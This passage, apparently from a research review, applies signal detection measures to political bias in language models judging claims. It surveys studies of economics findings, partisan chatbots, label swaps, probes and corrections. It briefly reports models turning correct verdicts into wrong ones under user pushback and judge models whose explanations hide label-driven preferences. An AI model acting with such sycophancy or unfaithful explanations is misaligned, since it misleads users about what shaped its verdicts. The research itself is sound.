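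Many people still cite a 2024 paper by Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT in arguments about these causes. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using raw Pythia models of three sizes and four sets of facts, which covered science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. The 12 resulting models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, written by GPT-3.5. In 11 of the 12 models, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

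The researchers tested two explanations but did not settle on a cause. The first was political content in the training facts, which was rare, at about 2% or less, and they removed what they found. The second was that false facts and right-leaning statements might share some quirk of style, such as more negations. To test this, they trained a very simple model that learned only from short word sequences. Style could explain the lean for the everyday facts, which language models had written, but not for the other three sets.

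Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that training a model to be truthful makes it lean left. Such a model accepts the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate and public health, he argues, and that consensus tends to agree with liberal positions. The results by topic don't fit this explanation very well. Among the truth-trained models, the extra lean on climate change was too small to distinguish from zero, and scores on healthcare tilted right relative to the overall pattern. The models leaned furthest left on labour unions and furthest right on the death penalty. Climate did stand out in ordinary reward models, but those learn from human preferences.

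*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), which cites the MIT study, traces such biases to the raw model. That would be compatible with the MIT study's 2024 result, since every truth-trained model started from a raw Pythia model. The MIT study shows that training on non-political facts can change how a model scores political statements, but it doesn't measure a threshold gap.

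### Tests that separate the causes

One measurement can't separate two unknown causes. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts* explains that researchers need at least two conditions and must know how the biases in those conditions are related. For a language model, that means changing something that affects the gap differently depending on what causes the gap. The table gives the predictions, assuming the first three causes each add a fixed amount to the log-odds.

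| Cause of the gap | State that half of each side's claims are true | Supply strong evidence | Move the claims to an invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different priors for the two sides | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
| Skewed text about particular events | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap disappears |
| Caution about certain topics | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
| Discounting documents that support the right | Gap stays | Gap stays or grows | Gap stays |

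The easiest test is to tell the model the base rate, but if its criterion c barely changes with the stated rate, the gap will remain whatever its cause.

Strong evidence should overwhelm any reasonable prior. If a document makes a claim 100 times as likely to be true as false, a claim with a prior of 30% becomes 98% likely. A model that still rejects such claims when they help the right isn't just following its priors. With weaker documents, the size of the gap helps show whether it comes from priors. If the documents raise d′ from 2 to 4, a gap of 0.42 that comes from priors should fall to 0.21. Measuring such a small gap takes well over a thousand claims per cell because the model makes so few mistakes. Moderately strong documents are therefore more practical.

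Using invented countries prevents the model from relying on what it remembers about real events, much as randomly assigned teams did for human participants. The researcher can describe a fictional country's minimum-wage rise and supply made-up employment figures that give each claim a correct answer. Without correct answers, d′ would be meaningless. Any remaining threshold gap can't come from text about that event, though it may come from general beliefs about minimum wages.

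Swapping party names shows whether a label alone changes the verdict. Swapping the party of a real mayor can make a true claim false, so it is safer to change the party of an invented official or of the person posting the claim. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) applied the method to posts by Spanish party leaders. Models played voters of different parties and rated how much they supported each post, not whether it was true. On topics other than corruption, a rival leader's name lowered support for an identical post, while a name from the voter's own side made little difference. The name of Santiago Abascal, of the right-wing party Vox, lowered support the most.

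AlDahoul and Zaki recommend adding two controls to such tests. The first is to swap irrelevant details too, such as a poster's star sign, to measure how much answers change for no good reason. The second is to include a detail that should matter. They required models to rate posters with two earlier false posts as less credible than others, because a model whose answers don't change even with that record may not be using the profile. A swap test can also miss a real gap, since a model's answers may not change with party labels even if its threshold for accepting claims that help the right is higher.

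A model's explanation of its verdicts can't be relied on to show what caused a threshold gap. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models judging answers favoured those labelled as written by an expert or a human over those labelled as written by a language model, but their explanations didn't mention the labels.

**Internal activations** seem to offer a more direct test. A probe trained on the model's internal activity could estimate how true each claim seems before the model answers. If the probe's scores were even-handed and the answers were not, the gap would probably arise late, closer to a decision bias. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three mistaken assumptions behind most such probes:

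- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale. In the 16 open models they tested, the two were not symmetric, and a separate signal marked statements that were neither, such as claims about made-up cities.
- The labels match what the model knows. A probe trained on human labels may learn the labellers' judgments instead of the model's.
- The signal sits at the last word of the statement. It may appear earlier and fade.

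Common probes didn't transfer reliably between settings, and sometimes did worse than asking the model. Their scores also aren't calibrated probabilities, so an offset of 0.3 between left-leaning and right-leaning claims has no clear meaning. A lean in the probe could come from its own training, even if it was trained only on non-political facts. The MIT reward models were trained on such facts and still scored left-leaning statements higher.

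Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence about cause than reading them. In OLMo 2, AlDahoul and Zaki found the direction in the activations that separated low-status from high-status jobs, then pushed the activations along it. The same kind of push moved the base model's answers towards "true" and the post-trained model's towards "false", by about as much as changing the job in the profile did. Probes could read the job almost perfectly at every stage of training, so training had changed how the model used the information rather than whether it was present. Researchers could run the same experiment on the political lean of claims.

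### Whether to call it bias

Even if these tests show that a gap comes from accurate priors, people disagree about whether the model is biased.

Locke and Robinson measure bias as the distance from the best threshold, so a threshold gap is not necessarily bias on their view. A model with accurate priors of 70% and 50% should have one, and removing it would make the model less accurate wherever those priors hold. Hagendorff goes further and objects to calling models' left-leaning tendencies "bias" at all. He argues that training for honesty and harmlessness inevitably makes a model lean left, and that a model which gave false or fringe claims equal weight would look more neutral but be less honest.

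If the right makes more false claims, that doesn't justify a threshold gap, because a model with the same threshold for both sides will already reject more of the right's claims. A threshold gap means that the model treats equally well-supported claims differently. Only accurate priors, or a real difference in how harmful mistakes are, could justify that.

On the other view, a claim should be judged on its own evidence, whatever the record of the side it helps. AlDahoul and Zaki say that doubting a claim because of who makes it is a form of testimonial injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule in a test that swaps the reliability labels on sources, leaves the sources' names and texts unchanged, and requires the verdict to stay the same. In two examples from the paper,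 a small fact-checking model changed its verdict.

Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 and accurate priors that 70% of left-leaning claims and 50% of right-leaning claims are true. The thresholds that maximize its accuracy lead it to reject 16% of true right-leaning claims but only 8% of true left-leaning ones. Using the priors raises its accuracy on left-leaning claims from 84% to 86%, a small gain for a fact-checker whose users expect equal treatment. With a d′ of 1, the gain is six points, which strengthens the case for using priors, but the model also treats true claims less equally, rejecting 31% of those on the right and 9% of those on the left.

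Measurement can address part of the dispute. Multiplying Model A's thresholds of −0.29 and +0.29 by its d′ of 1.99 shows that they are optimal if the prior probability that a claim is true is 64% for claims from the left and 36% for claims from the right. If a researcher found that half of each side's claims were true where people actually use the model, accurate priors couldn't justify the gap.

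## What tests of language models have found

No published study appears to compute d′ and c for a language model separately on left-leaning and right-leaning claims. The signal detection studies of models do not cover politics. Cacioli examined confidence in factual answers, Laubrock examined the recognition of AI-written text, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two formulas to assess whether a model acts when it should. Political studies mostly report accuracy, agreement or average ratings.

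Laubrock's results suggest that the method fits models at least approximately, and some political studies include enough figures for a rough signal detection analysis. The researchers did not report d′ or c, so all the d′ and c values below are calculated from their published rates.

### Twenty models and 878 economic findings

The most informative study is by Lee and colleagues, who found that 17 of 20 models did better on findings that suit supporters of government intervention. The researchers started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. They asked four models which result a supporter of intervention would expect and which a supporter of free markets would expect, and kept the 1,056 findings where the majority answers for the two supporters differed. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of these classifications. One accepted 94% of them and the other 98%,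 although both saw each classification before judging it.

Of the 878 cases in which the published result matched one side's expectation, 507 (57.7%) matched the interventionist expectation and 371 matched the market expectation. The models read a paragraph of context and chose whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed. The 13 closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, were right on 72.5% of the interventionist findings and 64.1% of the market findings. The seven open models, whose weights anyone can download, were right on 66.1% and 51.9%.

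Like the 100-question test of chatbots, this design yields only one d′ and one c, because a wrong market answer is both a missed left-leaning truth and an accepted right-leaning falsehood. These pairs of figures are therefore not separate results for left-leaning and right-leaning claims.

Both d′ and c can be calculated by counting an interventionist answer as a "yes". For closed models, the hit rate is the 72.5% of interventionist findings they got right, and the false-alarm rate is the 35.9% of market findings they got wrong. That gives a d′ of 0.96 and a c of −0.12. If each finding counts as two claims, one for each side, c is −0.12 for left-leaning claims and +0.12 for right-leaning ones, a threshold gap of 0.24. A threshold gap would also appear if the models knew more about one side's findings than the other's.

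The calculation treats every wrong answer as the other side's answer, but many wrong answers matched neither side, such as "mixed" when one side expected an increase and the other a decrease. This can badly distort the results. Llama 3.1-8B was right on 51.1% of interventionist findings and 41.8% of market findings, which gives a d′ of −0.18, as if it systematically confused the two kinds of finding.

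The tables of errors imply that the average model made about 13 more mistakes in the interventionist direction than in the market direction. Lee and colleagues also report that 59.5% of the answers that matched either side were interventionist. Together, the two figures imply that the average model gave the interventionist answer to about 105 market findings and the market answer to about 92 interventionist ones, if the 59.5% share refers to the same 878 findings. Another 103 or so of its mistakes matched neither side.

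| Average of 20 models | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mistake counted as the other side's answer | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Mistakes that match neither side left out | 79% | 32% | 1.29 | −0.18 |

Leaving answers out can itself distort the results, as it does with "unsure" answers, so the second row is only an estimate. It implies a threshold gap of about 0.36, close to the 0.29 shift that the meta-analysis of misinformation experiments found in human partisans. However, those experiments could measure d′ separately for each side's news.

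### Whether the economic lean is a mistake

Because 57.7% of the findings support the interventionist side, a judge would be right most often by leaning towards interventionist answers. The threshold that maximises accuracy is about −0.32 at the closed models' d′ of 0.96, and −0.24 at the cleaner estimate of 1.29. The models' average thresholds were −0.12 and −0.18 respectively, so they leaned less than would maximise accuracy. Their lean made little difference to accuracy. At a d′ of 1.29, a neutral threshold would give 74.1% accuracy and the models' average threshold 74.6%.

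This leaves open whether the models are biased about economics. Lee and colleagues warn that published findings may not represent true effects, because researchers choose which questions to study and journals choose which results to print. A model could therefore have accurate expectations about what journals publish and still be wrong about what policies do.

Market findings might also be harder. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate each finding's difficulty from 1 to 5, then matched 352 findings from each side by subject and difficulty. The average gap in accuracy fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 percentage points, and c, calculated the simpler way, moved from −0.14 to −0.13. But GPT-5-mini was itself one of the 20 models tested, with a gap of 9.7 points. If its lean led it to rate market findings as harder, matching on its ratings would have hidden part of the lean. A five-point scale may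 also miss differences in difficulty.

A regression on all 878 findings gives a similar result. With the model, subject, difficulty and direction of the effect held constant, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for interventionist findings (a coefficient of 0.406). The regression compares accuracy on the two kinds of finding, so it measures c, which is about −0.12 on the usual scale. Without the control for direction, the coefficient was 0.455, so some of the apparent lean may come from a preference for particular answers, such as "positive", regardless of their politics.

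Another possible explanation is that models rely on intuition. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports that models often fail on counterintuitive policy findings. They were right 39% of the time on a case about fines at daycare centres and 38% on one about right-to-carry gun laws, compared with 69% across all the cases where they had to predict the direction of an effect. Reasoning step by step helped mainly when the intuitive answer was correct. If market findings are more often surprising, a model that relied on intuition would do worse on them even if it favoured neither side. Researchers could test this by having people rate how surprising each finding is.

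### The models without a lean

Three of the 20 models were slightly more accurate on market findings: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table compares them with some of the others using the simpler calculation, because the published figures don't allow the cleaner count for individual models.

| Model | Right on interventionist findings | Right on market findings | d′ | c |
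|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | 0.82 | −0.28 |
| Grok 3-mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | 1.25 | −0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 55.8% | 0.63 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | 1.02 | −0.15 |
| Grok 4-1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | 1.43 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | 1.89 | +0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | 0.99 | +0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | 1.05 | +0.05 |

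The margin of error on each c is about 0.09, so the exceptions show no detectable lean. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned about as much as GPT-5.2, although Lee and colleagues call the Claude family a notable exception.

The researchers' other measure makes Opus look more market-leaning than it probably is. It subtracts mistakes in the market direction from mistakes in the interventionist direction, then divides by all mistakes. Opus scored −10.2%. But there were 507 chances to give a wrong market answer and only 371 to give a wrong interventionist one, so a model with equal error rates on both kinds of finding would score below zero. If a third of such a model's mistakes matched neither side, as in the average model, it would score about −10%. The imbalance also helps explain why only 15 of the 20 models scored above zero on the full set, while 18 did on the matched set, which has equal numbers of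 findings from each side.

The lean varied by subject. The gap in accuracy was 20.2 points for healthcare and 14.7 for welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 for trade, which had just 38 findings. The lean persisted under five rewordings of the prompt.

Lee and colleagues think that the lean arises partly in pretraining. Qwen 3-8B had a gap of 9.9 points before instruction tuning and 20.3 after, and the gap in Qwen 3-14B grew from 11.5 to 16.4. They suggest that companies' training methods then strengthen or weaken the lean, and caution that the pattern may not reflect ideological preference alone. The most recent models they tested tended to have smaller gaps or slight market advantages. Newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models have since come out, so the averages describe an earlier generation.

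### Chatbots with left-wing or right-wing sources

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built the kind of claim set that the economics study lacked. They collected 200 recent political headlines, half of them false, and asked 356 Americans how good each would be for Democrats or Republicans if true. They dropped 43 neutral headlines, then randomly drew 33 of the rest for each combination of truth and political lean.

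The study was mainly about readers. In two experiments, 705 Americans checked headlines with chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. A left bot could search only left-leaning news outlets and was told to express left-wing principles. A right bot was set up the same way with right-leaning outlets and right-wing principles. Each reply opened with the verdict "true", "false" or "unverifiable".

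| Bot | True headlines judged correctly | False headlines judged correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 88–91% | 90–91% | 2.5 to 2.7 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| Right | 80–86% | 85–91% | 1.9 to 2.4 | −0.02 to 0.25 |

The ranges for d′ and c cover every combination of the published accuracies. In these ranges, "unverifiable" is a wrong answer, so it counts as "true" when the headline is false. Counting it as "not true" for every headline would raise both d′ and c.

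The right bot seems to have been somewhat worse at telling true headlines from false ones. At the middle of each range, its d′ is about 0.4 lower. However, the set has only 66 true and 66 false headlines. If each bot had been tested on a separate set of that size, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.8. Both bots were tested on the same headlines, which narrows the margin, but the published rates don't show by how much.

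If the difference is real, either the outlets or the instructions could have caused it, since the bots differed in both. The outlets seem more likely. All the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, which both bots had to cite where possible. But 62% of the true ones came from Reuters and the Associated Press, and a bot that searches only partisan outlets may find nothing to confirm a story those outlets didn't cover.

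These numbers compare two bots, but they don't show whether either bot treated left-leaning and right-leaning headlines differently, because the published accuracy figures combine both kinds. He and colleagues could check this with the verdicts they already have, although with 33 headlines per cell the margins of error would be about 0.6 for the threshold gap and 1.2 for the sensitivity gap.

Readers' trust in a true headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale when a bot wrongly rejected it. Their trust in a false headline rose by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other when a bot wrongly accepted it. Rejecting true headlines therefore did more damage per mistake, which is a reason to avoid a very high threshold for accepting headlines as true. However, the headlines that the bots misjudged may not be typical.

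### Changing the words or the poster

When a test compares different claims, they may not be equally hard to judge. *PolBiX* (Jakob, 2025) avoided that problem by using pairs of German claims that state the same facts in words with different political connotations. Judgmental words affected the six models' verdicts more than political leaning did. A few models showed signs of political bias, and asking them to be objective didn't remove it.

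Researchers who test a model on left-leaning and right-leaning claims could easily mistake this sensitivity to tone for partisanship. If the right-leaning claims contain more loaded words, a model that is less likely to accept claims with such words will have a higher threshold for accepting the right-leaning claims. Researchers could also use Jakob's pairs to measure a threshold gap if they counted acceptances separately for true and false claims.

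AlDahoul and Zaki kept the claim fixed and changed the person posting it. Their study comes closest to a signal detection analysis of political fact-checking, because it measures discernment separately from the tendency to answer "false". Discernment is the difference between a model's average scores for false and true claims, on the z scale. It was between 0.70 and 0.85 in five raw models and between 1.11 and 2.34 in the six post-trained models built from them. Unlike d′, discernment isn't divided by the spread of the scores, so it can rise just because a model's answers are more extreme. Laubrock found that post-training often makes answers more extreme.

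In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki also tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 800 claims. None expressed more doubt about posters with lower-status jobs than about those with higher-status jobs. Claude Haiku 4.5 expressed slightly less doubt about the lower-status posters, by 0.62 points on a 100-point scale. The profiles did affect the models' responses, since all seven expressed more doubt when a poster had a record of two false posts.

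That is reassuring about one social cue, but it doesn't show how these models treat claims that favour one party. AlDahoul and Zaki mention a repository by Lamasheva (2026) that swaps party labels on similar claims, but such swaps can miss an effect of the political lean of the claims themselves.

### Models and motivated reasoning

Human partisans may accept some claims too readily because they want them to be true. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts that create such motives in people affect models in the same way. They repeated four political experiments on ten models; the original experiments had 8,558 participants. In one of the originals, people were told they would have to justify either their party affiliation or their opinion, then read about an energy law. Those who expected to justify their affiliation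 moved towards their party's position.

The models mostly didn't follow the human pattern. Pate and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of results are in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. Only three of the 22 correlations they could calculate for policy support were significantly positive, and the highest was 0.53. They also checked whether each prompt had the same effect on support in models as in people, either raising it, lowering it or leaving it unchanged. The models matched the human result in 36% to 71% of cases in one study and 17% to 54% in another.

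The experiments measured support for policies and the perceived strength of arguments. These have no true or false answers, so d′ and c can't be calculated from them. The models were also given no political identity, so a prompt about justifying one's party had little relevance to them. The result still suggests that we can't infer the cause of a model's threshold gap from research on people, because a model could learn a gap from its training text without anything like a wish to defend its side.

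Refusals also limited the comparison. Pate and colleagues dropped a model from a study's analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition, which excluded Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four studies. Most of the ten models, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now mainly of historical interest.

### Favoured leaders and flattering falsehoods

*Do language models favor their home countries?* comes closer to testing factual judgment, though it also used old models. The researchers asked GPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral models to rate six world leaders. All four rated Macron, Biden and Zelenskyy favourably and Putin and Trump unfavourably. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping favourably overall, and it rated Macron higher.

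The study then compared these ratings to the models' agreement with false claims. In GPT and DeepSeek, a more favourable view of a leader led to more agreement with falsehoods that flattered that leader. This result measures false alarms but not the matching hits, so it could reflect either a lower threshold for accepting praise of favoured leaders or a lower d′. Adding true flattering claims about the same leaders would distinguish the two.

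GPT agreed much less often with falsehoods that attacked leaders, and DeepSeek refused to discuss those about Xi and Macron. The researchers attribute this to guardrails against toxic content.

A claim can help the right by praising a Republican or by attacking a Democrat, so a political test that balances only truth and lean can give misleading results. If most left-leaning claims praise Democrats and most right-leaning claims attack them, a model that is reluctant to accept attacks on anyone would show a threshold gap against the right. Each combination of truth and lean should therefore contain the same mix of praise and attack.

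### A general tendency to answer "true"

Some models also accept or reject most statements regardless of politics. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) gave six models 100 genuine hotel reviews and 100 fabricated ones and asked which were truthful. The results show how misleading accuracy can be, although the models are from 2024 and 2025 and spotting a fake review is a different task from checking a fact.

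| Model | Genuine reviews called truthful | Fake reviews called truthful | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74% | 27% | 73.5% | 1.26 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 56% | 0.97 | −1.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 56% | 62% | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 20% | 60.5% | 0.61 | +0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73% | 55% | 59% | 0.49 | −0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53% | 50% | 51.5% | 0.08 | −0.04 |

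GPT-4.1 ranked second-worst by accuracy but second-best by d′. It accepted almost every review, so its accuracy was barely above chance, but it accepted genuine reviews more often than fake ones. Its exact d′ rank is uncertain because both its acceptance rates were close to 100%, which gives its d′ a margin of error of 0.64. DeepSeek V3, by contrast, showed almost no bias and almost no ability to tell genuine reviews from fake ones.

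Jittham reports that the three models that reason before answering called 50% of reviews truthful on average, compared with 70% for the others. But DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called more reviews truthful than its V3 model did.

In another condition, the user told the model that its first answer was wrong, whatever it had said. All six models then called more reviews truthful. The average increase was 11 percentage points according to the individual results, although Jittham gives it as 12.8. On average, 19.4% of judgments changed from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported fall is 6.3 points. The pressure probably lowered c, but its effect on d′ is unclear.

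A model's leaning towards "true" can change with the prompt. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked models whether people believed the arguments they had written. The models, including larger ones, called most arguments truthful. When asked to reason step by step, they called most arguments deceptive instead. They performed close to chance on these texts, so they had almost no sensitivity, and the change in prompt shifted their threshold.

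On factual questions, models can lean towards either "yes" or "no". On the Chinese search questions collected by Liu and colleagues, every model has a c below about −0.18, which means it leans towards "yes". These values exclude "uncertain" answers, which made up 57% of the answers from one model, Qwen-Max.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) describes a GPT-based classifier with the opposite bias, toward calling claims false. It correctly identified 92% of false or mostly false PolitiFact claims but only 52% of true or mostly true ones, which gives a d′ of 1.48 and a c of +0.69. The researchers chose the cut-off on its scores, so the bias reflects their procedure as much as the model. Because 91% of the claims were false or mostly false, rejecting every claim would have been correct 91% of the time, compared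 with about 89% for the classifier.

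## Choosing a correction and checking what it changed

Better information can narrow a sensitivity gap, and changing thresholds can close a threshold gap. Either correction can also change the other measure, so a developer has to test for both gaps again.

### Supplying evidence

The PolitiFact study by DeVerna and colleagues shows how much evidence can help. It tested how well 15 models matched the site's six ratings on more than 6,000 claims. Without outside evidence, the standard models had macro F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.32 out of 1. The reasoning models that beat their standard counterparts scored only 0.06 higher on average, and one scored 0.03 lower. Web search helped OpenAI's models considerably but not Google's.

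The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the few that best matched the claim. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.90, and it got 86% of ratings exactly right, up from 27%. The percentage gains partly reflect low starting points. The largest gain, 351%, took one of Meta's Llama models from 0.15 to only 0.66.

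Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top six 98% of the time. A model could therefore score well by copying the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information, not their ability to reason about it. That may be true, but testing it would require removing the verdicts and leaving only the evidence.

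The study doesn't report results by party or by the lean of the claims, so it can't show whether evidence narrows a sensitivity gap. It also measures accuracy by agreement with PolitiFact, so copying any bias in the site's verdicts would raise a model's score.

A calculation shows when evidence would narrow the gap. If a model combines its own knowledge with independent evidence from documents in the best possible way, the total is

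d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

where d′₁ is what the model could achieve alone and d′₂ is what the documents could achieve alone. The table applies this to Model B, the hypothetical model that judges right-leaning claims less well.

| Documents supplied | d′, left | d′, right | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| Equally informative for both sides (d′ of 3) | 3.95 | 3.32 | 0.63 |
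| Less informative for the right (3 and 1.5) | 3.95 | 2.06 | 1.89 |

Documents that are equally good for both sides nearly halve the gap. In the last row, B improves on both sides, but the gap grows because the documents help more with left-leaning claims. A developer should therefore check how well a collection covers each side before connecting a model to it.

Documents can also move the threshold if they confirm truths better than they expose falsehoods. In the PolitiFact study, the search was noticeably worse at finding the right summary for "Pants on Fire" claims, the most blatant falsehoods.

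### Closing a threshold gap

The most direct correction is to apply a separate cut-off for each lean to the model's log-odds or stated probability. Recalibrating by lean shows where to put the cut-offs. The correction doesn't change the order in which the model ranks the claims, so it doesn't reduce the model's ability to tell true from false.

The main drawback is that a classifier has to label the lean of every claim users ask about. Suppose a developer corrects Model A, the hypothetical model with a threshold gap of 0.58, but the classifier assigns a fifth of each side's claims to the other side. The correction then moves the thresholds for those claims further in the wrong direction, leaving a gap of about 0.22.

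Any error in the original measurement also carries over to the cut-offs. With 100 claims per cell, the margin of error on Model A's gap was 0.30. If the true gap were 0.40 and the developer corrected for the measured 0.58, the model would then have a gap of −0.18, in favour of the right. A retest on the same claims would show no gap, so the developer needs new claims to detect the mistake.

Instructions are easier to apply because they don't require access to the model's scores. In their November 2026 study of refusals, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt at three levels of clarity. The kind of prompt had a much larger effect on the criterion for refusing (partial η² = .286) than on discrimination (.080). Clearer wording also lowered the criterion (.188) but had no significant effect on discrimination (.014).

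The kind of prompt affected c and d′ by more similar amounts than those figures suggest. Average c differed by 0.25 between prompts that stressed refusing and prompts that stressed answering. Average d′ was 2.46 with prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 with prompts that stressed evidence, a difference of 0.21. Estimates of d′ are less precise than estimates of c, which lowers the partial η² for d′. The difference in consistency is more convincing, since only the criterion moved the same way in every model. A developer can't assume that a new prompt will leave d′ unchanged in any particular model.

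This study is about refusals, so applying it to political claims is an inference. It also moved only one threshold, whereas closing a gap between two thresholds means moving them by different amounts. An instruction to be more sceptical might raise both of Model A's thresholds by 0.25, from −0.29 and +0.29 to −0.04 and +0.54, which would leave the gap at 0.58. An instruction to apply the same standard to both sides addresses the gap more directly, but it works only if the model can detect its own lean. Jakob found that asking models to be objective didn't remove their signs of political bias.

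Further training changes the model itself, so the trained model needs no classifier or special prompt. A developer could train the model on true and false claims from both sides and reward correct verdicts. But the model would also learn any errors in the answer key, including a bias against one side. Training can also have side effects. In Laubrock's study, post-training improved some models' judgments of negated statements but made models worse on average at recognising AI-written text.

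If a gap comes from accurate priors, closing it by any of these methods will also cost some accuracy.

### What happened with fake-news games

Research on human readers shows why a correction needs testing on both discrimination and response bias. In the online game Bad News, players spend about 15 minutes acting as fake news producers and learn six tactics, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. Early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game, and concluded that it helps people spot misinformation. Some of these studies left ratings of true headlines out of their main analysis or didn't report them at all.

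*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used ROC curves to reanalyse five studies of the games Bad News and Go Viral!. Control groups played Tetris or nothing. Relative to the controls, the games improved discrimination by 0.08 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. They also shifted response bias towards "false" by a statistically significant 0.41 standard deviations, so players had mostly become more suspicious of all news.

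However, the estimate for discrimination is imprecise. Its published z-score implies a 95% interval from about −0.22 to 0.38, so the reanalysis can't rule out a useful improvement.

The largest of the five studies, with 13,564 players, did show slightly better discrimination. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of headlines. The true ones were obviously reliable, while the false ones, which the original researchers had written, were more ambiguous. Players who became more suspicious of everything would still believe the obvious truths, so only their belief in the falsehoods would fall, which is the same pattern that better discrimination would produce.

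*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of the original experiments with 353 undergraduates and more true tweets. Among those who played Bad News, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. The game had no detectable effect on discrimination, and the results were about eight times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one.

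The main reply was *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), one of whom, Sander van der Linden, had helped develop Bad News. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos of this kind improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes this as a direct rebuttal of the 2023 reanalysis. The meta-analysis is strong evidence against the idea that such lessons can only spread distrust, but an average over many lessons doesn't show that each of them works.

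An experiment with 1,002 people in India found that discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations after they played the game. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the improvement may have occurred because the second set was easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave 150 Indian participants the same headlines and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly, although a study of that size could easily miss a small effect.

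Feedback may make the game more useful. Seabrooke and colleagues list a later experiment with 2,558 players, some of whom also did exercises with feedback. Those who only played became more suspicious, by 0.35 standard deviations, and no better at telling true from false. Those who also did the exercises had a smaller increase in suspicion (0.16) and became slightly better at telling true from false (0.06). Together, the studies suggest that some versions of these lessons slightly improve discrimination, while others mainly increase suspicion.

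A developer could make the same mistake with a language model. Suppose an instruction to watch for right-wing misinformation raises Model B's threshold for accepting right-leaning claims by 0.5. The share of false right-leaning claims that Model B accepts would fall from 24% to 11%, which would look like a success on a test made only of false claims. But the share of true right-leaning claims it accepts would also fall, from 76% to 58%, and its d′ would not change.

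The retest needs true and false claims of comparable difficulty from both political sides. The developer should run the original and corrected models on the same new claims, so that easier claims aren't mistaken for an improvement in the model. Concluding that the correction left d′ intact requires an equivalence test, because a statistically nonsignificant drop isn't enough to show it.

### Which rates to make equal

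Even with perfect measurements, a developer has to decide what equal treatment means, and for Model B the possible meanings conflict. B accepts 90% of true left-leaning claims and 10% of false ones. The table keeps those rates fixed, assumes half the claims are true, and shows what B would do with right-leaning claims under four standards.

| What is equal for both sides | Accepts, true right-leaning | Accepts, false right-leaning | Accuracy on the right | Threshold gap |
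|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (c) | 76% | 24% | 76% | 0 |
| False-alarm rate | 55% | 10% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 45% | 73% | −0.58 |
| Share of accepted claims that are true | 37% | 4% | 67% | 1.03 |

If the developer holds the false-alarm rate at 10% on both sides, B will reject almost half of the true right-leaning claims. B will also have a threshold gap of 0.58, the same as Model A's. If the developer equalizes hit rates instead, B will accept nearly half of the false right-leaning claims. Under the last standard, a verdict of "true" is correct 90% of the time for both sides, but B can meet that standard only by rejecting most of the true right-leaning claims.

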